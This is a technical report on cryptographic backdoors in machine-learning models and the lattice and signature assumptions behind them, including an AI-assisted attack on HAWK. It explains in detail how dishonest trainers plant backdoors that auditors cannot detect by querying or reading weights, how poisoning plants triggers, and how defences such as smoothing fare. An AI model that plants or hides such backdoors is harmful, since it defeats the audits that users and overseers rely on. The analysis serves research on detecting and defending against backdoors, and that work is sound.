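Even careful estimates can be wrong by a wide margin. HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, relies on structured lattices. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. The model took about 60 hours (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack cut the estimated work to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38 for the smallest version of HAWK. For the two larger versions, the estimates fell from 2^150 to 2^108 gates and from 2^288 to 2^182 gates.

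The attack still takes exponential time, so an asymptotic theorem that rests on HAWK's assumption would be unchanged. The larger versions also remain impractical to attack, although 2^108 gates is fewer than Bitcoin miners perform in a year. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement.

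On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, the structured lattices behind NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The attack is a large asymptotic improvement but has had no practical effect so far. A module lattice is built from polynomials, each of which has n coefficients and represents an n-by-n block of numbers. The number n is called the degree, and the rank k is the number of blocks along a side of the full matrix. ML-KEM-512 has n = 256 and k = 2.

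The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had two weeks' notice of the results. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial in n. The algorithm applies to certain problems, including some versions of LWE, on module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which the standards also use.

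CIRG estimated, with help from AI models, that the actual algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest version of either standard. Setting every constant and poly(k) to one in the formula gives only 256^8 = 2^64 quantum operations for ML-KEM-512 (own arithmetic), which would be alarming if it were accurate. The new attack does not threaten either standard, because known attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far out of reach. It would also need a large quantum computer.

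The way the standards scale also protects them. The speed-up grows with the degree n, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank k, which steeply increases the computation the attack needs. This dependence on k was easy to miss at first. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider the structured problems hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, reproduces a later update, which adds that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed at higher rank.

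CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography without delay, at the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to adopt them faster and called for an urgent re-evaluation of earlier projections, because AI tools for analysing ciphers are improving quickly.

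The day before, US security agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The warning contains no numbers to use in an estimate.

### Choosing an assumption for a safety theorem

If a theorem rests on structured lattices, the estimated hardness now depends on whether the attacker has a quantum computer. Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, so an auditor with ordinary computers is no closer to exposing a backdoor built on ML-KEM's parameters. The new quantum attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which is longer than polynomial time, so it does not refute the claim that no efficient quantum auditor could find the backdoor. But if the construction gains security by raising n at a fixed rank, the bits of security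 against a quantum auditor now grow at most in proportion to (log n)^2.

The episode left plain LWE, which has no such structure, looking more secure. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security.

Cryptographers chose structured lattices because they make keys smaller, and Aaronson asked in 2022 why they did not accept larger ones. The case for larger keys is stronger when the key sits inside a language model. At ML-KEM-512's dimensions, the coefficients take up 1,024 numbers with structure and 262,144 without it. The larger figure is 0.0004 per cent of a model with 70 billion parameters (own arithmetic). The overhead would be greater for a construction that needs many copies of the coefficients or does heavy computation on them, but an author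 who picks the structured version should say what it saves.

A proof that a structured problem is as hard as an older one does not establish that the structured problem is hard either. A 2012 paper by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev claimed very strong guarantees for ring-LWE, the rank-one case, on the assumption that the hardest problems on ideal lattices are hard. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), five months before the November results, that no expert today would recommend ideal lattices as a foundation. If those problems turn out to be easy, the proof gives no evidence that ring-LWE is hard, though it might still be.

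Who benefits from a better attack on the assumption depends on the theorem. If the theorem says that a backdoor is undetectable, a better attack helps the auditor, who can keep a copy of the released weights and try again in ten years. The developer cannot lengthen the key hidden in those weights after release. If the theorem protects the user, the defender has to notice the new attack and replace the scheme before an adversary uses the attack.

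Most of the assumptions in the alignment papers date from before AI systems did serious cryptanalysis, and part of the case for them was that experts had tried and failed to break them. HAWK had the same kind of support. AI systems are also good at finding mistakes in constructions built on an assumption. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to show that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or don't meet their stated claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, and its commitments could be opened to show any message. The underlying assumption survived in every case, so even a perfect estimate of its hardness would not have predicted these failures.

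CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. Such a record for continuous LWE or sparse parity would be better evidence of hardness than the problem's age. Until one exists, authors can test their security margins against the loss seen in HAWK, whose largest version lost 37 per cent of its bits of security. The same proportional loss would reduce the work needed to break ML-KEM-512 from 2^143.8 gates to about 2^91, which is within reach of the rented cluster if we ignore memory. A construction would have to start with about 203 bits to have 128 left after such a loss (own arithmetic). LWE is a different problem from HAWK's, and nothing suggests that it will lose as much.

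## Backdoors that cannot be found by querying the model

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on held-back applications, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the company has built in a backdoor, a secret way to get any application approved after a few small edits, and it sells the edits to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) to introduce the first of the backdoor theorems. They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes), and that no efficient auditor who only queries the model will detect it.

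### A signature check beside the classifier

The theorem relies on digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for any message, which is a string of bits that anyone can check with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody should be able to produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert, so the theorem needs only the mild assumption that one-way functions exist.

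The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, as on practically every ordinary input, it gives the original classifier's answer. The trainer holds the signing key, so they can get any answer for any input by changing the signature part and one other bit, which specifies the answer.

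The proof is that the original and altered models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so anyone who finds an input on which they differ has found a valid signature. An auditor who did that without the key would have forged a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage. The signature construction meets this definition when auditors have only black-box access. Other constructions in the same paper also meet it for white-box access, in some simple networks with random features.

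Non-replicability is a separate property. If a backdoor is non-replicable, getting hold of a hundred edited applications along with the originals does not help the bank make another one. Most classifiers have adversarial examples even without a backdoor, meaning inputs that a slight change pushes to a different answer. The formal definition therefore compares two adversaries who each look for a pair of similar inputs with different answers. One can request as many backdoored inputs as they like, but handing back one of these does not count as success. The other gets none. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first adversary's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the second's.

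### The seven steps applied to the signature backdoor

The theorem covers every training procedure, so it applies to the bank's model and to any other classifier (step 1). The auditor can query the model but cannot read it, and never receives a backdoored input (step 2). The security parameter belongs to the signature scheme and does not depend on the model's size (step 3). The guarantee is therefore equally strong for a model with a million parameters and one with a trillion.

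The reduction is also tight (step 4). We turn an auditor into a forger by running the auditor, answering its queries with the original classifier and checking each query for a valid signature. The forger succeeds whenever the auditor queries an input where the backdoored model differs from the original. So the auditor's advantage is at most the forger's chance of success, and the only loss is the time it takes to answer the queries.

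Suppose the signature scheme is Ed25519, which is widely used and based on an elliptic curve, and the auditor has 2^80 operations and 2^29 queries, about a year's worth at 1,000 a minute (step 5). If each query is a thousand-token prompt to a model with 70 billion parameters, answering them all takes about 2^76 operations, which adds little to the 2^80. The best known attack on the curve takes about 2^126 steps, and its chance of success grows with the square of the number of steps. After 2^80 steps it succeeds with probability 2^-92, which bounds the auditor's advantage (own arithmetic, with one operation per step). A real customer would do worse, because the attack needs the public key and someone who can only query the model doesn't have it.

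The backdoor takes the dishonest trainer almost no computation (step 6), since an ordinary processor checks a signature in well under a millisecond. The guarantee therefore holds at deployed sizes for a model behind a web interface (step 7).

In practice, the backdoor is limited by the size of the input and by the assumption about access. The proof requires an input longer than the signature plus one bit. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) compares two signature schemes on image classifiers. An Ed25519 signature has 64 bytes and fits into a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A signature from Dilithium2, which NIST standardised as ML-DSA-44 to resist quantum computers, has 2,420 bytes and does not fit. The table shows our calculation for inputs in which each colour value or word can carry one bit.

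| Input | Ed25519 (512 bits) | ML-DSA-44 (19,360 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Image of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) | 17% of the values | does not fit |
| Image of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 values) | 0.3% of the values | 13% of the values |
| Text | 512 words | 19,360 words |

A loan application might have 200 characters. An Ed25519 signature would overwrite 64 of them, and a clerk would notice. Under the theorem this is still a small change, because distance is the number of bits that differ.

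Short inputs do not make the bank safe, however. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that replaces the signature with a secret checksum of n bits, which any given input satisfies with probability 2^-n. With n = 128, using the backdoor changes at most 129 bits of the input, and an auditor with 2^29 queries finds it with probability at most 2^-99 (own arithmetic). Anyone who reads the code or sees enough backdoored inputs can use this backdoor. The signature's extra length therefore provides non-replicability, which a trainer who only wants to hide from queries does not need.

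The input may have to be much longer if the check must be a shallow neural network. A general theorem in the same paper achieves constant depth by including a full record of the checking computation in the signature. Suppose, for illustration, that the check used 100 million logic gates. The input would then have to carry roughly 100 million bits. Some lattice-based signature schemes avoid this, and their checks fit into four layers.

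The assumption that an auditor can only query the model fails for anyone who downloads it. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, and they accept that someone who reads the model may spot it. But an auditor who reads the code, including the public key, still cannot produce an input that triggers the backdoor, and so may know that the backdoor exists without being able to demonstrate any misbehaviour.

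Further training may not remove the backdoor either. On ordinary inputs the check always has the same result, so in most natural versions gradient descent, the usual training method, has nothing to adjust in the check. The paper also proves that running three copies of any network and taking a majority vote makes it completely immune to gradient descent. However, this would increase a 70-billion-parameter model to 210 billion parameters, and the owner would surely become suspicious if fine-tuning changed nothing.

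### Whether poisoned training data can do the same

The signature backdoor requires control over the model itself. Many attackers can only add examples to its training data, an attack called poisoning. For example, an attacker might add thousands of prompts that contain a secret pattern, each paired with a harmful answer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples, such an attacker cannot make the rule impossible for the defender to work out.

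The main lemma is that installing a trigger rule in this way is the same as learning it. The attacker takes a sample of inputs, labels each one as a trigger or a non-trigger, and trains the model on them. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, with some error rate for each. Checking whether the model misbehaves on an input therefore classifies that input by the rule, with the same error rates. Since only the labels carried information about the rule, the training procedure has learned it from labelled examples.

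Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. When poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to rebuild the rule, then use it to screen inputs. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it too can affect the weights only through the labels.

The lemma is unusually easy to apply to a real model because it has no hidden constants. A rule that took 10,000 examples to install takes at most 10,000 to rebuild. Kaneko also gives a general bound from learning theory, which grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules a network can express. If we set that dimension to 7 billion, the number of parameters, and allow 5 per cent error, the general bound is about 4 × 10^11 examples (own arithmetic, hidden constant set to one). Kaneko acknowledges that the general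 bound is useless at this size.

The running time can be a problem because the defender has to repeat the attacker's training. This is usually feasible for a fine-tuning run, but if the attacker poisoned the original training data of a frontier model, an exact repeat could take 10^27 operations. A procedure that needs less computation might work just as well, but the lemma does not guarantee it.

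Kaneko tested the theory on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to print a fixed phrase when the input was a trigger. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers below 1,024. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

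The table gives results with 10,000 triggers. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on non-triggers, so guessing scores 0.50. The first two rows show the range over the four models, and the last three show averages for published attacks.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
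| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the easy rule, attacker and defender both started near chance at 10 triggers and improved together, but neither improved with the hard rule. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on it, but could not apply the hard rule to new inputs. That rule belongs to a family related to LWE, though at 16 numbers it is far below cryptographic size. Kaneko chose it because gradient descent fails on it, so the experiment shows what fine-tuning cannot install, while the claim about all efficient procedures still rests on the proof.

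In a second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tested six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 to measure how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get below 5 per cent error. At every k, their typical requirements were equal or one tested size apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

All of this assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Kaneko suggests they could come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or from investigating an incident. Collecting enough of them may be hard. If one loan application in a million carries the trigger, a bank would have to check ten billion applications to collect 10,000 triggers (own arithmetic), and would need some way of recognising them.

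Kaneko also tested a defender without ready-made labels, using Piccolo, an existing program that searches a model for likely trigger strings. The defender tried Piccolo's suggestions on the backdoored model and labelled them by how the model behaved. This worked as well as true labels for one or two strings and took about one sample size more for three to eight. Some runs failed to reach the target with nine strings, and most failed with ten. Rebuilding a rule from examples is therefore no harder than installing it, but nobody has shown that a defender can always get the examples.

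The theorem also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or optimise the training inputs against a secret key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor is planted through something other than the labels. Recognising a single trigger as it arrives, without knowing the rule, is a separate problem, covered by other theorems.

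### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. Similar inputs then produce similar averages, even if the model is untrusted, so a small edit can no longer flip the result. Accuracy falls as the noise increases.

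The theorem applies to models that output a number between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ and two inputs are a distance r apart, their smoothed outputs differ by at most e√2 · r/σ, or about 3.8 r/σ. Smoothing increases the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L measures how quickly the correct answer can change with the input.

The 2022 paper gives an example in which L is at most d^(-3/4), the model's average error is ε, and σ = εd^(1/4). The error then at most triples, and someone would have to flip on the order of √d input bits to change the output much. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388. With ε = 0.05 and the theorem's actual constants, however, the guarantee for that image doesn't cover even one flipped bit, because it covers only edits of length up to 0.064 and flipping one bit is an edit of length 1. The input would need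 about 9 billion values for the guarantee to cover one flipped bit. Calculating the effect of the noise more precisely increases the covered length almost fivefold, which is still too short to cover one flipped bit in the image (own arithmetic).

Smoothing also requires a number of queries that Goldwasser and colleagues describe as constant. At 99 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 106,000 queries per prediction to estimate the average to within 0.01, and about 1,060 to estimate it to within 0.1 (own arithmetic).

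Even weak noise may scramble a signature hidden in an image, whatever the bound allows. The attacker can respond by making larger edits or by using an error-correcting code, which lets the check recover a slightly damaged signature. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out a more basic weakness. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one particular person can corrupt the model on every input near that person's. Averaging the model's answers over those inputs then still gives the wrong answer, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

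Their alternative is to query the model far from the suspicious input. The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, we pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and add the results. The first two calls use random-looking inputs, so whoever chose x and y cannot steer them to inputs the program gets wrong. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

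For a model that should compute a linear function, the defender in the 2024 paper picks two random points on a straight line through the input, queries the model at both and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the correct output for the input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. Each point is uniformly distributed when considered alone, so it almost never triggers the backdoor. The defender needs no fresh labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the size of the input. The algorithm draws 320 pairs of points for each unit of its security parameter s, so at s = 40 it makes at most 25,600 queries per prediction (own arithmetic). The theorem guarantees only that the chance of failure is negligible in s.

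This method needs a very accurate model. In high dimensions, two random points on such a line lie at almost the same distance from the input, so a small error at either point grows enormously when the line is extended. The theorem requires the received model to be 20n times more precise than the answers the defender wants, on at least 99 per cent of inputs, where n is the number of input values. The table shows what this theorem and the paper's others require. The figures are this report's own calculations, with s = 40 and any hidden constants the theorems leave open set to one. For decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of yes-or-no tests, the figures assume the defender wants a clean model with 1 per cent error.

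| Correct answers follow | Input size | Accuracy the received model needs | Fresh labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision tree of depth 5 | 1,024 bits | wrong on 1 input in 37,000 | 1.1 million |
| A decision tree of depth 10 | 1,024 bits | wrong on 1 input in 38 million | 1.3 billion |
| A linear function | 150,528 values | 3 million times the wanted precision | none |
| A quadratic function | 150,528 values | 4 × 10^11 times the wanted precision | none |

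The received model must be accurate to about 3 × 10^-8 for the linear method to give answers within 0.1 on the image-sized input. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent differences that small between numbers near 1. A defender could instead learn the linear function from scratch with about 150,000 exact examples. An improved version of the method reduces the loss of precision from a factor of about 3 million to about 46,000, again with constants set to one. However, it needs some labelled data and assumes nobody has tampered with the noise in the correct answers.

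The decision trees belong to a larger class, in which the correct answer is a sum of a few strong patterns, each depending on whether an even or odd number of certain bits are 1. The defender queries the model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strengths on fresh data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the final model. For trees of depth 10, this takes far less computation than the standard method of learning from random examples, which needs on the order of 2^100 steps (own arithmetic). But the defender needs a model that is wrong on only one input in 38 million, and few trained models are that accurate. The number of queries is also given only as a polynomial, so it cannot yet be calculated.

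All these methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple region, such as all strings of 1,024 bits or a convex set, but loan applications, photographs and prompts are not spread this way. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some assumption about the task is necessary, because if the correct answers have no structure, querying a suspect model helps no more than collecting new labelled examples. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. None of the theorems yet gives a bound that a defender could calculate for a language model.

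## Backdoors that cannot be found by reading the weights

Anyone who downloads a model with a signature backdoor can see the signature check in it. To hide a backdoor from someone with white-box access, a dishonest trainer needs weights that look honestly trained. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues found two ways to produce such weights, both for networks with a single hidden layer. In each, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

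### Networks with random features

The first construction is for random Fourier features, a method that leaves the hidden layer random and trains only the weights that combine its features into an answer. Each hidden unit computes a feature cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random Gaussian weights and b is a random shift.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector ω and draws every weight vector g so that g·ω lies very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding ω to an input then flips the sign of every feature, and so flips the classification. The weights bunch into evenly spaced layers along ω, and distinguishing them from honestly drawn Gaussian weights is the continuous LWE problem. Anyone who sees an input before and after ω is added can subtract one from the other to recover ω, which makes it easy to steal, unlike a signing key.

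The theorem allows ω to change only d^(1/c) of the d input values, for any whole number c, which keeps the edit small. But the number of changed values is also the dimension of the lattice problem that hides ω. For an image of 784 pixels and c = 2, that dimension is 28, which is small enough for a laptop to solve the problem. The proof also places g·ω within d^-10 of a half-integer, or about 10^-29 here, which is far finer than 32-bit weights can store. A more careful proof could probably reduce the precision needed. For an error of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the honest algorithm needs about a million features, and so about 830 million weights (own arithmetic, hidden constants set to one).

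Even a perfectly hidden ω would be of little use, because people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. A rough calculation (own arithmetic) suggests why it holds. If ω changes 28 values, its length is 10.6. But the features vary so quickly that a step of length 1 in almost any direction makes them practically unrelated to their previous values. Someone without the key who changes a single input value by 1 therefore flips the classification about half the time, and can try another value if that fails. A useful classifier would need inputs much closer together than 1, so ω would be even longer relative to the distance between them.

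The second construction uses ReLU features. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The network outputs yes if the average feature exceeds a threshold. The trainer draws the weights with variance 1 + θ instead of 1 along a secret direction that involves at most about √d of the d input values. Adding λ times that direction to an input pushes the average over the threshold. Detecting the extra variance is the sparse PCA problem. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch the proof for a number of features proportional to d, and say they did not try to optimise the construction.

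This guarantee is weaker than the one for cosines. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor's advantage tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. In fact, it tends to zero only if θ does. An auditor can add up the squares of all the weights, and the total tends to be slightly too large in a backdoored network. With as many features as inputs and θ = 1, this test has an advantage of 0.28 however large the network is. At θ = 0.1 the advantage drops to 0.03, but the proof requires λ to exceed 1/θ, so the edit must then be more than ten times as long as the input.

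An outsider can also attack the network effectively without knowing the secret direction. In a network with as many features as inputs, the weights have a variance of about 4 along some direction by chance, compared with at most 2 along the secret direction. Anyone can compute the higher-variance direction from the weights. The backdoor owner's only benefit is an edit that changes 28 pixels instead of all 784 (own arithmetic).

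### Inputs that collide

Bogdanov and colleagues address both weaknesses. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power would not help an auditor find it, and they prove how much more its owner can do than an outsider. Their results apply to a particular class of networks and a different kind of attack.

The first layer must multiply the input by a random Gaussian matrix A that maps n numbers to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and training must not change A. The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, which means they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only by limited factors. The distortion is the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. The inputs must be made up of whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

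The backdoor is a secret pattern z of n values, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input x changes every value, but A(x + z) is almost the same as Ax, so the two inputs collide, meaning the model's output barely changes. This is the reverse of the bank's problem, where a tiny edit changed the decision. A trainer might use the backdoor to get an altered image past a system meant to detect alterations. But the trainer cannot choose what the alteration looks like, because z is random and looks like noise.

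Such a pattern can go undetected because honest random matrices contain similar ones, as a counting argument shows. The product of one row of A and one pattern z typically has magnitude around √n, and the magnitude falls below κ√n with probability roughly κ. This happens for all m rows with probability about κ^m. There are 2^n patterns, so a random matrix has about 2^n · κ^m whose product with every row is this small, which is at least one as long as κ is no smaller than 2^(−n/m). Nobody knows how to find these patterns efficiently when m is large. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing each row at random from those whose product with z is this small.

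This procedure favours matrices with many good patterns, because each pattern is another chance to draw the matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the number of good patterns varies little between matrices, so the bias is small. They measure the bias by the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any auditor can have, however powerful.

Their main result, Theorem 7, has two parts. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. And if standard lattice problems are hard, the strength of the backdoor is at least about

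2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion)

Strength is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with two different inputs, divided by the largest gap that the owner gets by adding z. A strength below 1 means the backdoor is useless. The first part of the theorem is nearly the best possible, because an auditor who sums the squares of the entries of A also gets an advantage proportional to √(m/n).

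### The price of a small distance

A network with a small m suits the two parts, because the distance is small and the strength is large, but it makes the hardness assumption less likely to hold, because collisions are easier to find. I calculated the table's values with hidden constants, logarithmic factors and the distortion all set to one.

| Input values n | First-layer outputs m | n/m | Distance | Guaranteed strength |
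|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 16 | 49 | 0.14 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 784 | 64 | 12 | 0.29 | 22 |
| 784 | 256 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.02 (vacuous) |
| 150,528 | 256 | 588 | 0.04 | 2^575 |
| 2,560,000 | 256 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2^9985 |

At m = 16, a distance of 0.14 would allow some auditor to do noticeably better than guessing, though the sum-of-squares test has an advantage of only 0.04. Including the logarithmic factor doubles the bound to 0.28. Reducing the distance to 0.01 requires an n/m of 10,000 without that factor and about 117,000 with it.

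The strengths in the table also assume that outsiders cannot find good collisions. The evidence comes from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how much A can shrink a list of whole numbers between −B and B when the list is chosen by someone who knows A. Its algorithms reach a factor of about √(m/n)/B. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm gets much below 1/(B√n) if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. But the proof lets m grow and requires n and B to be at most polynomial in m. Theorem 7 likewise requires m to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

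These results are not useful at m = 16, where ordinary lattice reduction does far better than the formula suggests. An outsider can select 280 of the 784 pixels, let the two images differ by up to 255 in each, and run BKZ with blocks of only 20 vectors. By a rough estimate, this produces two images whose first-layer outputs are about 2^-80 apart, whereas the owner's are about 2^-43 apart (own arithmetic). The strength is then far below 1, compared with 5 trillion in the table. At m = 256 the same attack finds nothing useful, but the theorem also guarantees nothing for 784 pixels. No choice of m gives 784-pixel images both a small distance and a proven strength. With m = 256, a distance of 0.01 requires 2.56 million input values, about as many as in a colour photograph of 924 by 924 pixels.

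The precision of the weights also limits the owner. In the first row of the table, the pattern should change each first-layer output by at most 5 × 10^-14. If the trainer rounds A to 32-bit numbers in the usual way, the change grows to almost 10^-6 (own arithmetic). The proof assumes the weights have as many digits as needed.

Depth weakens the bound further. The theorem covers networks with leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The usual factor is 0.01, so each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100. In their example, Bogdanov and colleagues set m = √n and the number of layers to n^(1/4), and derive a strength that grows exponentially in m. With the usual factor, otherwise ideal layers and constants set to one, we calculate that this strength passes 1 only when n reaches about 4,400.

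### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network's frozen first layer turns an image's 784 pixels into 256 numbers. They trained the network to produce an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar items should lie close together, rather than to name the item, because a final layer with ten outputs would have to compress its input, which a bi-Lipschitz layer cannot do.

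A simple classifier that used the embedding got about 89 per cent of the test images right, against at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The theorem's conditions therefore leave room for some learning. Making a visible change meant adding a scaled-up copy of z to the images. This could have pushed some pixels past black or white, so all the images were first made greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. An altered picture of an ankle boot then landed much closer to the original than another picture of an ankle boot did.

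These are the sizes in the third row of the table, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues say they can make colliding pairs closer by orders of magnitude, depending on how much statistical undetectability they give up. They leave the actual total variation distance to future work.

They tested hardness separately, on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30. They planted a pattern z for which the length of Az was between 1.6 × 10^-10 and 3.3 × 10^-10, and ran three algorithms that look for collisions without knowing the pattern. The best algorithm reached lengths of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13 respectively, from which they infer a strength of about 10^9.

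That figure is probably much too high, because none of the three algorithms uses lattice reduction. The researchers tried LLL, a lattice reduction algorithm from 1982, on matrices with up to 50 columns. With m = 0.3n, it failed to find the planted pattern if κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make it fail above 50 columns, but lattice programs can calculate to any precision. In a 100-dimensional lattice, the planted pattern corresponds to a vector at most about a third as long as any unrelated vector. Finding the shortest vector in such a lattice takes about 2^29 steps by the 2^(0.292β) formula for sieves (own arithmetic, lower-order terms set to zero).

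The planted patterns were also too strong to be statistically undetectable. A 30-by-100 matrix generated without a backdoor contains a pattern that strong with probability below 2^-700 (own arithmetic), so finding one proves that somebody planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that very strong backdoors lose statistical undetectability, but suggest that efficient tests might still miss them. A standard normality test found nothing odd in the rows of one matrix with a planted pattern, but an auditor who can reduce a 100-dimensional lattice has a much better test.

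### Which models meet the conditions

No mainstream transformer meets the theorem's conditions. Language models take discrete inputs, as the theorem requires, but their first layer is a trained lookup table, and a pattern of plus and minus ones can't be added to a word. Transformers also rescale the numbers between layers to a standard size, which maps points that differ only in scale to the same point and so rules out a bi-Lipschitz bound.

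Image models usually don't meet these conditions either. Their first layer is trained, and many use ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero. The first layer also often compresses too little. For example, a small vision transformer typically turns each patch of 768 colour values into 384 numbers, so n/m is 2.

Random projections do meet the conditions. Engineers use them to shrink data before searching for similar items, and the part of the theorem about the matrix A applies to them without any neural network. The user has a defence here that takes little computation. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that a client could supply the random numbers used in training. If the user picks the seed for A, they can regenerate the matrix and check that the supplier used it. The check also works for the two networks from 2022, whose hidden layers keep their initial random weights.

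The construction may also have an honest use. A trainer who knows z can reveal z to prove that they trained the model, and anyone can check the claim with two queries.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 describe ways to plant backdoors in more ordinary networks by changing the weights after training, so controlling the seed would not prevent these backdoors. Both papers include experiments, but one also has a proof, while the other has a conjecture.

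*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents the backdoor that comes with a proof. The attack works on classifiers that end in fully connected layers, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. For each of these layers, the attacker picks a secret sparse direction and adds random multiples of it to the weights of some units, then adds Gaussian noise to the same weights to hide the change. A trigger, a faint pattern added to the image, pushes the signal along the first secret direction. Each layer passes the signal to the next, and the last one steers it to the class the attacker wants.

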